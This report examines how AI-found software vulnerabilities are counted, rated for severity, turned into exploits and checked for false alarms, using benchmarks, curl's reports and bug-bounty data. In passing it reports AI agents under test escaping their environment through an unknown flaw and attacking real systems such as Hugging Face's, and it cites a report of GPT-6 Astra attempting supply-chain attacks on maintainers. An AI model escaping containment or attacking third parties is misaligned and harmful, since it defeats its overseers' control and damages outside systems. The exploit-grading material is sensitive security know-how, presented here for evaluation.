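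The firm's rating of high is easier to defend. Docker's *CVE-2026-42600* notes that every machine in the cluster holds the secret needed to make a token. An intruder who took over one machine could therefore use the flaw to read files on the others.

### What source code does not show

In both cases the model had found a real error, but the error's severity rating fell, mainly because of what an attacker would need before exploiting it. MinIO's code shows that it checks a signature, but not who knows the root password or how well they protect it. Temporal's code shows that an internal component can act as an administrator, but not how many operators run the server that way or whether the people sharing a cluster work for one company or for competitors.

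Severity is harder to rate in large systems. Tenable, which also sells security products, tested Mythos Preview on code and found that a flaw may be in one service while the attacker's entry point is three services upstream. A model that reads only the flawed service's code cannot tell whether an outsider can reach the flaw, so it may rate the flaw too high by assuming that anyone can, or too low by assuming that nobody can.

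Human analysts face the same problem. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Talos* (2026) compares two ratings of a 2022 flaw. Talos, Cisco's security research group, judged that an attacker needed local access, a user account and some action by another person. NIST's analyst judged that the flaw could be exploited over a network without an account or anyone else's help, and cited a lack of information as the reason for choosing network access. Claude's ratings may be high partly because it also assumes the worst when facts are missing.

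Giving the model some of those facts might help. In the curl scan, the model had the project's written security policy and rated the one accepted flaw low to medium, while the curl team rated it low. That is only one flaw, but the two ratings were much closer than those for Temporal or MinIO.

### Whether maintainers rate their own flaws too low

Maintainers are not neutral judges of severity, because a severe flaw can embarrass them and force an urgent release. Temporal's low score shows how much these ratings depend on judgement. Temporal rated the possible loss of integrity and availability as low, although an attacker could delete another customer's workflows. A customer who lost orders this way might reasonably call the damage serious. The flaw also affected Temporal's cloud service when attacker and victim shared the same part of it. NIST has not published its own score for the flaw.

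NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Apache Software Foundation* (2026) includes a 2022 software flaw that Apache, the supplier, rated lower than NIST's analyst did. Apache recorded no loss of integrity, while the analyst recorded a low loss.

A few such cases do not establish a general bias toward low scores. When Zhang and colleagues compared scores for thousands of flaws, suppliers tended to give higher scores than NIST did. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects may behave differently from the companies in that comparison, especially when they have hundreds of reports to deal with.

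However, maintainers' bias cannot explain why Claude overstated severity in the May result. The reviewers then were mostly outside security firms with no product of their own to protect, and they still moved 31% of the real findings out of the top two severity levels. Some of the further gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers' may come from maintainers underrating flaws in their own software.

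### Severity in the public record

A model's inflated rating does not necessarily end up in the public record. The CVE record for the Temporal flaw lists the supplier's score of 2.3, not Claude's rating of "critical". Claude's ratings affect Anthropic's own totals more. In May the company estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers. It used ratings from firms or maintainers where it could, but relied on Claude's for flaws it had sent without review, 175 of which Claude had rated high or critical.

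Lbath and colleagues found that, throughout 2026, CVE records that named an AI system as finder were rated high or critical about as often as other records from the same issuers. This is some evidence that issuers were not inflating severity ratings in public records by copying them from AI-written reports.

The result is limited because most records do not name the tool that found the flaw. The comparison group must therefore include some AI-found flaws, which would make the two groups look more alike. Weak findings may also drop out before anyone issues a record, so the comparison shows little about how accurately a model rates its raw findings. It does suggest that the AI-found flaws on the public list are about as severe as the others, at least in the issuers' judgement. Individual projects can differ. Lbath and colleagues note that Stenberg sees mostly low- and medium-severity flaws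 in curl.

The share of all scored records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. The increase remained when Lbath and colleagues compared only the same issuers and types of vulnerability. With the mix of issuers held at its 2025 level, the share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in the later months of 2026. It was already rising by about four percentage points a year before it rose by 11 points in 2026.

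Records that name an AI finder cannot have caused that jump alone, because they make up less than 3% of the total and are no more severe than the rest. Many records name no tool, however, and AI may have contributed to the jump through those. Lbath and colleagues consider the trend consistent with language models and other new tools finding severe flaws that earlier searches had missed. Issuers may also have begun to give similar flaws higher severity scores, perhaps with help from their own language models, and holding the mix of issuers constant would not rule that out.

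People also complain about inflated public scores for flaws that AI didn't find. Sonatype, which sells tools for checking open-source components, reported that NVD scores overstated severity in 62% of cases and understated it in 34%. These figures treat Sonatype's own ratings as correct, so only 4% of the scores would be accurate. When experts disagree that often, a different rating from a second reviewer is weak evidence that the first was wrong. Consistent disagreement in one direction, as the outside firms found with Claude's critical ratings, is stronger evidence of error.

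## The difference between a crash and a working attack

Raters can agree on a vulnerability's severity without anyone having built the attack that the rating describes. Most vulnerability counts are based on proofs of concept, which, as Cheng and colleagues point out, show only that a bug is reproducible or reachable. Several stages separate a proof of concept from harm to a real user, and a model can do very well at the early stages but fail at the later ones.

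### Six grades of exploitability

The image library from the earlier example can illustrate each stage:

| Grade | What somebody has shown | In the image library |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | An attacker's input gets as far as the faulty code | The photo site passes uploaded files to the routine that copies colours |
| Triggerable | Some input makes the error happen | A file with 300 colours halts the library under a sanitizer |
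| Controllable | The attacker can choose what the error does, within limits | The 44 surplus colours overwrite memory with values the attacker picked |
| Exploitable with normal defences on | The attacker gains something forbidden on a system set up as people really run it | The file lets the attacker run commands on the photo site's server |
| Usable in a chain | The flaw supplies one step of an attack that combines several | The file takes over a walled-off process, and a second flaw leads out of it |
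| Exploited in practice | Someone has attacked real users with it | A thief copies private albums from the site |

Two of the normal defences matter for most of the tests below. Operating systems place code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory may not know which address to overwrite. Browsers run web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes it over gains little access to the rest of the computer. Many tests turn off one or both of these defences, and a success under those conditions falls between "controllable" and "exploitable with normal defences on".

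Not every flaw passes through the grades in order. An attacker can exploit the OpenBSD flaw without fine control over memory, because crashing the machine is itself the harm. A flaw that is useless to an attacker on its own may still be useful when combined with others. Carlini and colleagues describe a browser attack in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape two layers of sandboxing.

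They also describe errors that the model could trigger but nobody turned into an attack. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the intended memory, and they thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. The model also found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, which cloud providers use to keep customers apart. This flaw lets one customer's machine write into the host's memory. An attacker could easily use it to crash the host, but the model did not manage to produce a working exploit. Each of these flaws adds one to a count of vulnerabilities, the same as the FreeBSD flaw, which the model turned into an attack that gives a stranger full control of a server.

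### Mozilla's rule for serious bugs

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs it credited to Mythos Preview "sec-high" and 80 "sec-moderate". Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a sec-high bug. Mozilla reserves "sec-critical" for bugs that meet the same technical standard but are already public or being used by attackers. A sec-moderate bug would rate sec-high if it did not need unusual and complex steps from the victim.

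Mozilla normally assigns these ratings based on crash symptoms, without building an exploit. If AddressSanitizer reports one of several predictable kinds of memory error, Mozilla assumes that an attacker could exploit the bug with enough effort. A sec-high bug is therefore triggerable, but Mozilla only assumes that it meets the later grades. Mozilla also says that one such bug is seldom enough to compromise Firefox. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the JavaScript engine controls only a sandboxed process for a single site, and generally needs further flaws to go beyond it.

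Mozilla gives two reasons for the rule. Anyone who tries to judge exploitability may dismiss a bug that an attacker could use, and the team would rather spend that time finding and fixing more bugs.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that supports the first reason. A fuzzer had found a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The fuzzer's test file crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error message in the version that users get. With the usual defences switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still developed the flaw into an attack that ran code of the model's choosing. An analyst who had dismissed the flaw because of the harmless message would have missed that it could be exploited. However, the attack failed once the researchers switched the defences back on.

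The rule is a sensible way to decide what to fix. Mozilla rated 180 bugs sec-high because it thought they were serious, but nobody tested how many of them could have led to a compromise.

Some of the bugs could only have served as one step in a chain of exploits. Mozilla published twelve of the reports, and several describe ways to escape the sandbox. Those reports assume that the attacker has already taken over the sandboxed process by some other means. To simulate that takeover, Mozilla lets the model change Firefox's code, as long as the changed code runs only inside the sandbox.

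Mozilla's logs also contain many failed attempts, which vulnerability counts leave out. The model repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a route that had worked for human researchers in recent years, but Mozilla had since closed it by changing the browser's design.

### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash from each run. The grades range from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a test can feed data into a program. They did not tell the models where the flaws were.

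Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten full hijacks, all on fully patched software. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, produced between 250 and 275 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, one at tier 3, and none above that. Mythos Preview had a little over twice as many mild crashes, but only Mythos Preview achieved any hijacks. Hijacks made up less than 2% of its crashes, so the number of crashes would be a very poor estimate of the number of working attacks.

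A second test measured only exploitation. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, or 250 attempts per model. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 attempts (72.4%) and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. The test program imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages, but lacked the browser's sandbox and other defences.

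The 181 successful attempts seem to have depended on very few flaws. *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the system card in which Anthropic reported the model's test results, covers a version of the test without the two flaws that were easiest to exploit. In that version, the model still achieved at least partial success in 85.2% of attempts, but it ran its own code in only 4.4%. Two flaws account for only ten of the original 250 attempts, so a drop that large suggests that the model had switched to them in many attempts that started from other crashes.

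Recognising the two most useful flaws among 50 is a skill that attackers value. But a reader might take a success rate of 72.4% to mean that the AI exploited most of the flaws in a list, which is a different skill.

### One model at six levels

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured the steps between a crash and full control. They gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, along with the patch that had fixed each one, and left V8's own sandbox switched on. Each model had three tries per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each. Automatic checks then established which of 16 capabilities it had demonstrated, such as triggering the flaw or reading memory it should not reach. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which four of the models reached each level:

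| What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Gained some control beyond it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models are practically equal on the first row, because the patch shows where the faulty code is. GPT-5.5 triggered about three quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview, but it had no successes on the last row. Mythos Preview's own success rate is 100%, about half or 44%, depending on the row.

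Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, so those scores could not show how much better one was at building exploits.

Cheng and colleagues give Mythos Preview's result as 21 flaws instead of 18 because they include a second version of the test, in which the harness prompts the model to continue if it stops early and to finish when its turns run low. The model ran its own code on 16 flaws in that version, and on 21 in at least one of the two versions. Tier 1 is the highest tier in ExploitBench but the lowest in Anthropic's crash test, so readers also need to check which scale a result uses.

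Even the highest level does not give an attacker control of the whole computer. Cheng and colleagues compare it to controlling one browser tab, so a real attacker would need to exploit more flaws to go beyond that.

ExploitBench can also understate what a model has achieved. Lee and Brumley give credit only when a result holds in three rounds with different memory layouts, although an attacker might accept an exploit that works one time in three. Counting crashes can also miss bugs, even ones that are useful to an attacker. When the part of V8 that turns JavaScript into machine code makes a mistake, it often produces wrong instructions without crashing, and the usual detectors miss it.

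### With defences off and on

Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of software. Their 898 tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets an input that triggers a known flaw and has two hours to turn it into an attack that retrieves a secret the model should not be able to read. The main test turns the standard defences off.

Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. In the other 69 it used a different flaw, often one it had found nearby while examining the intended one. Wang and colleagues count only the 157 as successes because they wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular flaw. Someone who wanted to know whether it could break into a particular program would count all 226, although some of the other flaws in these old versions may have been in its training data.

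The choice of measure also affects the comparison between models. GPT-5.5 exploited the intended flaw in 120 tasks, 37 fewer than Mythos Preview, but retrieved the secret in 210, only 16 fewer.

The researchers then re-ran the successful tasks with standard defences on:

| Target | Mythos Preview, off | Mythos Preview, on | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
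| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's attacks and 82% of GPT-5.5's. On V8, the gap between the models was much wider with defences than without, which fits the ExploitBench results. On the kernel, GPT-5.5 was ahead with or without defences, so the models' ranking depends on the target.

These totals probably understate what the models could do. Each model had one attempt per task, and when Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it was still solving new tasks towards the end. Even a perfect model might score below 898, because nobody knows how many of the flaws are exploitable.

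### Scores from autumn 2026

Newer models have performed much better than this. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model, gives percentage scores for several models. OpenAI ran its own two models without production safeguards, and the Mythos models are versions of Anthropic's Fable models with fewer safeguards.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 |
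| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5 | 30.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not given | 30.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 22.0 |

Mythos Preview had 157 successes on ExploitGym in the spring, a score of 17.5%, with a two-hour limit. OpenAI gave its two models no time limit, but says they are fast enough that this makes little difference.

An ExploitBench score combines the capabilities a model demonstrates over five attempts at each flaw, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It is therefore not the share of flaws a model can exploit, and a model can earn much of it without ever running its own code. Some of Astra's score may also come from memory. Socket mentions a task in which Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one.

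OpenAI had the same concern and built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 11.5% when Sol ran with fewer limits. Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100%, because the new test requires the model to run its own code, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow this. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it cannot have remembered.

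*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, describes 226 challenges on real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. In one challenge, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. The browser's sandbox was off, however, and Irregular notes that a complete attack would also have had to escape the sandbox. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

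OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports stronger results from expert-led assessments. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. These results may differ from Irregular's because the experts chose different targets or gave the model more time and better tools. OpenAI's result shows that Astra can reach the top grades, but Irregular's suggests that it does not do so routinely.

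A model can also improve at finding flaws without improving as much at exploiting them. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 found flaws at close to Mythos 5's rate in Anthropic's crash test, and that the company says it deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. Counting discovered vulnerabilities would make the two models look nearly equal, although Mythos 5 is considerably more dangerous in an attacker's hands.

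### Predicted and recorded attacks

All these tests measure what a model can do with a flaw, not whether anyone uses it to attack real users. Two public sources are meant to measure such attacks.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, updates the scores daily using a statistical model with hundreds of variables. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot see all the data or how the model calculates a score, and that its evidence of attacks probably favours those that arrive over a network, which are easier to detect. EPSS also covers only published CVE records, so most of the "thousands" of flaws in Anthropic's April total could not have had a score, because their details were still secret.

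CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). It normally adds a flaw only when there is credible evidence of real attacks, and federal civilian agencies must fix listed flaws by a set date. In February 2026 the catalogue had 1,513 entries, fewer than one for every 200 of the 332,207 CVE records. VulnCheck's list, which includes CISA's entries and draws on more sources, had 4,599.

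Both lists are minimum counts, because someone has to notice an attack and report it. CISA also updates its catalogue by hand and mostly on working days, which can delay an entry by two or three days. Even so, few disclosed flaws lead to known attacks. Akhoundali and colleagues cite earlier research which found that more than 80% of the flaws that the exploitability component of CVSS marked as likely targets were never exploited.

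Neither source measures how hard a flaw is to exploit. Attackers may ignore an easy flaw in a program few people use and work hard to exploit a difficult one in a popular phone. If a model finds a flaw and the maintainer fixes it before any attacker notices, the flaw should never appear in CISA's catalogue. If AI-found flaws are absent from the catalogue, they could have been harmless, or defenders could have fixed them in time.

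### The time from disclosure to attack

AI developers have warned that attackers with capable models could exploit a flaw within hours of a fix being published. The fix shows where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build an exploit from little more than a CVE identifier and a reference to the corrected code. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to do this. One such exploit, for the Linux kernel, took the model less than a day and cost under $2,000.

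So far, public records do not show the expected change in the time from disclosure to attack. Lbath and colleagues compared a decade of CVE records with the dates when exploits first became public and when flaws were added to lists of exploited flaws. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably.

One possible explanation is that attackers lack access to the best models. None of the eight publicly available models in Lee and Brumley's main test managed to use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code. GPT-5.5 was available to the public, but Wang and colleagues found that it made no progress towards an exploit in any task with OpenAI's default safety filters on. But Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a developer's filters, caught up within months in how independently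 they could find flaws and prove them real. Proving a flaw real doesn't always require a working exploit, however, so attackers may still have lacked the most important skill, which is building one.

Attackers may also have had little reason to write exploits faster. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch for software on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. An attacker who needs a week to write an exploit still has many unpatched machines to target, so cutting that week to a day gains little.

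A change could have happened without showing in the records. Lists date an attack by when somebody confirmed it, which may be long after it began. Attacks that come before disclosure can't shorten the average time from disclosure to attack, because they have no such interval. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and then attacked several real systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The average would also stay the same if attackers exploited twice as many flaws at the old speed.

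In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. The interval should begin to shrink around then if limited access has been holding attackers back, but it may hardly change if slow patching already gives them all the time they need.

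## False alarms in static analysers and in AI bug reports

Every flaw in those exploit tests was a real bug. A tool that searches new code also mistakes some working code for flawed code, and an unchecked total includes these false alarms. The makers and users of static analysers have struggled with false alarms for more than twenty years. Their experience explains much of what happened when language models began to report bugs.

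### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small units programmers divide code into, and 10 of them are vulnerable. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones from the 9,990 sound functions. So 9 of its roughly 109 alarms are real, a precision of about 8%.

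All three of the detector's scores are correct. Its recall is 90%, its precision is 8%, and its false-positive rate, the share of sound functions that it flags, is 1%. The precision is so low because sound functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 999 to 1. If p is the share of functions that are vulnerable, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

- precision = (r × p) ÷ [(r × p) + f × (1 − p)]

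Changing the code or adding a filter gives very different results:

| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector as described | 9 | 100 | 8% | 90% |
| The same detector on code with 100 vulnerable functions | 90 | 99 | 48% | 90% |
| The first case, plus a second check that removes 95 false alarms and one true one | 8 | 5 | 62% | 80% |
| A cautious detector that reports one flaw, correctly | 1 | 0 | 100% | 10% |

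The second row shows that the same detector has higher precision on neglected code, because there is more to find. To reach 90% precision on the original program with the same recall, it could wrongly flag only one sound function in 9,990. That is a hundred times fewer than before, so high precision on software that experts have already searched is much more impressive than the same precision elsewhere.

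A tool can easily get a perfect score for finding bugs or for avoiding false alarms if the other score is ignored. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, pointed out that a tool can find every bug by reporting every line as a bug, and can avoid all false alarms by reporting nothing.

Writers also use "false-positive rate" for the share of a tool's reports that are wrong. In the first case that share is 92%, while the false-positive rate in the strict sense is 1%. Anyone comparing two published rates needs to know which definition was used for each.

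### Why developers stop reading warnings

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes how a research tool became Coverity, a commercial static analyser. In the developers' experience, when more than about 30% of the warnings were false, customers started to ignore the tool and real bugs got lost. The company therefore aimed to keep false alarms below 20% for its established checks.

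Some of those "false" alarms were correct. In an exchange from the article that Hans Dietrich quoted on a programmers' forum, the tool warned that the code inside a loop could never run, because the loop's counter started at 1 and the loop continued only while the counter was below 0. The programmer called the warning a false positive, mistakenly believing that a loop always runs at least once. *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world* notes that Coverity simplified its tool because of how customers reacted to correct but complex reports.

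These are one company's observations of its customers, but interviews with developers produced similar findings. Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but false alarms and the way the tools presented warnings were among the main things that discouraged them.

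In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues call a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. By this definition, a correct warning counts as false if nobody understands it, and a mistaken one does not if it prompts someone to make the code clearer. Google required checks shown during code review to keep effective false positives below 10%.

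A tool's measured precision depends heavily on what counts as agreement with its warnings. During a week-long drive in May 2009, Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, an analyser for Java programs. They filed bug reports for 44% of them, which is the tool's precision if a bug report counts as agreement. If only a fix counts, its precision was 16%. According to the same commentary, a study of static analysis at Google found that very few of the problems were serious, probably because code review and testing had already caught the bad ones.

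Google's definition suits a company deciding which warnings to show its staff. It is less suitable for judging how well a tool understands code, because a correct report counts as a false alarm if the maintainer has no time to act on it.

### What static analysers missed

NIST has run a series of tests called the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) since 2008. Toolmakers run their tools on programs chosen by NIST and submit the warnings, and analysts judge a sample. The analysts soon found that "true" and "false" were not enough, so later rounds added categories for warnings that were correct but insignificant, for errors that affected quality rather than security, and for cases nobody could settle.

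Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues at NIST also found, in their *SATE V Report* (2018), that no single set of test programs is enough to evaluate static analysers. In ordinary software, analysts can check the warnings and estimate precision, but they cannot measure recall because nobody has a full list of the flaws. Researchers can measure recall exactly by planting flaws in small artificial programs, but these programs do not resemble real ones. Real programs with published vulnerabilities are a compromise, since researchers can at least check whether a tool finds the known flaws.

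Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner used this third kind of test in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (2022). They ran five free analysers and one commercial one on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining several tools reduced the share missed to between 30% and 69%, but flagged 15 percentage points more of the functions. The tools had scored well on artificial bugs in earlier tests, but those scores were a poor guide to how well they worked on real code.

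Two of the NIST researchers behind SATE, Aurelien Delaitre and Vadim Okun, also worked with Lbath and colleagues on their review of AI vulnerability research. The review scores AI systems by precision because their recall on real software is unknown.

### Coding agents in 2025

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) is one of the most detailed tests of unfiltered AI findings. Semgrep sells a static analyser, so it had some interest in showing the weaknesses of its new rivals. It ran Claude Code (with Sonnet 4) and Codex (with o4-mini) on 11 large open-source web applications. Both are coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit a project's files. Semgrep's researchers examined all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them on the running software.

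| Type of flaw | What an attacker could do | Claude Code: real / reported | Codex: real / reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | Get past a login or permission check | 6 / 58 | 5 / 37 |
| Insecure direct object reference | Open someone else's record by changing its number | 13 / 59 | 0 / 5 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the intended folder | 5 / 36 | 8 / 17 |
| SQL injection | Slip commands into a database query | 2 / 38 | 0 / 5 |
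| Server-side request forgery | Make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf | 8 / 65 | 8 / 23 |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another user's browser | 12 / 74 | 0 / 28 |
| All | | 46 / 330 (14%) | 21 / 115 (18%) |

Semgrep calls the final percentages "true positive rates", which normally means recall, but they measure precision. They also vary greatly between applications. All ten of Claude Code's reports of exposed records in one application were real, and none of its seven in another were.

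The prompt may have led to more false alarms. It told the agent that someone had already reported several vulnerabilities of the given type and asked it to find them all. An agent that accepts this has a reason to keep reporting doubtful cases even when the application has no vulnerabilities of that type. Semgrep used the same wording for every vulnerability type, so the test does not show how the agents would have done with a neutral prompt.

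Some of the false alarms were useful. Claude Code often suggested a safer way to write a database query that was already safe. Semgrep's researchers counted these reports as false positives, but Google would not have counted them as "effective false positives" if a developer had adopted the suggestion. In several other cases, the agent tried to fix correct code that displayed text in a browser and broke it.

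Many findings about exposed records looked right at first, but considerably fewer proved real when tested on the running application. A reviewer who only reads the explanations may therefore accept too many findings, especially from a model that writes persuasively.

The findings also changed from run to run. Three identical searches of one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. Someone who published the largest list would report almost four times as many findings as someone who stopped after the first run.

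### curl's reports from 2019 to 2026

The curl project is useful for following the change because much the same people have judged its bug reports for years. Its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, received 477 reports between April 2019 and October 2024. The team accepted about 15% as vulnerabilities and another 19% as ordinary bugs. The remaining 65% were neither, so most reports were false alarms even before AI tools became common.

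The share of reports that curl's team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. This figure covers every report that curl received, although people often cite it as evidence about AI. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that about 20% of submissions were obvious "AI slop". He suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who did not mention using it.

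curl was also an extreme case. Figures from HackerOne, the company that hosted the scheme, showed that reports to other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg thought the money was a large part of the reason for curl's trouble. Bad reports were expensive too, since each one occupied three or four people for anything from half an hour to three hours. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

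In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by April the confirmed share was back at 15% or 16%, although almost every report now showed signs of AI use. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when they had already come more than twice as fast as in earlier years. Because the confirmed share was the same as before the slump, the project was confirming at least four times as many vulnerabilities, an increase that the percentages for 2024 and 2026 don't show.

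Better models are a likely cause, but curl had changed its rules at the same time. Ending the payments removed a reason to send invented flaws, and may have discouraged careless reporters more than careful ones. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had noticed the same trend, so curl's rules are unlikely to explain all of it.

November brought a sample from a single source. curl had joined OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic searches open-source projects that ask for it. On 5 November the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, one of them rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

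| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The precision of this batch of 45 reports is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as true positives, and 91% if any real bug counts. The same judges assessed the reports in both cases. Stenberg said the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. His team had recently raised its threshold for low-severity flaws, so a year earlier it would probably have accepted a few more of the reports as vulnerabilities.

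### XBOW's record on HackerOne

XBOW, a company that makes an AI system for testing websites, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking of bug hunters in 2025. XBOW reported that the system had submitted nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities. Program owners had reached a decision on 886 of them and judged 72% of those genuine, according to Lbath and colleagues.

The figure depends on what happens to 208 reports that described a flaw somebody else had already reported. Of the other closed reports, the owners had fixed 130 and acknowledged 303, mostly without fixing them. They marked 209 "informative", a label for reports that need no action, and 36 were "not applicable". The same decisions support several percentages:

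| How to count | Genuine | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates are genuine | 641 | 886 | 72% |
| Duplicates are left out | 433 | 678 | 64% |
| Duplicates are failures | 433 | 886 | 49% |
| Only fixed flaws are genuine | 130 | 886 | 15% |

Like other rediscovered flaws, the duplicates are evidence of the system's skill if the earlier reports were valid, but they don't show how much the system helped the owners.

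XBOW says its system found the flaws automatically, but its security team reviewed every report before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules. The team also closed most of the 36 "not applicable" reports itself. The published figures don't show how many findings the reviewers held back. Lbath and colleagues give the result their lowest grade of evidence, which they use for figures that come from a system's own developer.

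### Rates above 90%

By late 2026 several AI systems had done better than XBOW. Lbath and colleagues collected these results:

| System | Date | Sample | Who judged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit, a research agent | May 2025 | Bugs it reported | Maintainers, who confirmed or fixed them | 94% |
| An agent for Android apps | August 2025 | Zero-days it reported | The system, as the review words it | 97% |
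| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 1,752 findings chosen for review | Outside security firms | 90.6% |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | May 2026 | Its findings in a comparison with XBOW | The security firm Doyensec | 96% |
| A published harness with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model | October 2026 | Reports on one company's code | Not stated in the review | 94.5% |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the systems because they rest on different standards. RepoAudit's 94% counts all real bugs, not only vulnerabilities. Anthropic's November scan of curl scored 91% by that looser standard. The firms that reviewed Mythos Preview's findings accepted vulnerabilities even if the maintainer might not fix them. A result that a system confirms for itself is also weaker evidence than one that a maintainer or an outside firm confirms, unless the check doesn't depend on the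 system's own judgement.

The table contains only successes because Lbath and colleagues were looking for the first systems to reach an expert's level of precision, which they generally set at about nine correct results in ten. It shows what the best systems can do, so a maintainer can't use it to predict how reliable a bug report from a stranger using a chatbot will be.

The review also contrasts curl, where 5% of reports were confirmed in 2025, with the encryption library wolfSSL, where 97% were. wolfSSL published its figure in October 2026 in a post about Anthropic's open-source programme, so it probably covers reports from one well-equipped sender, while curl's covers reports from anyone who hoped for a payment. This difference in senders may explain much of the gap.

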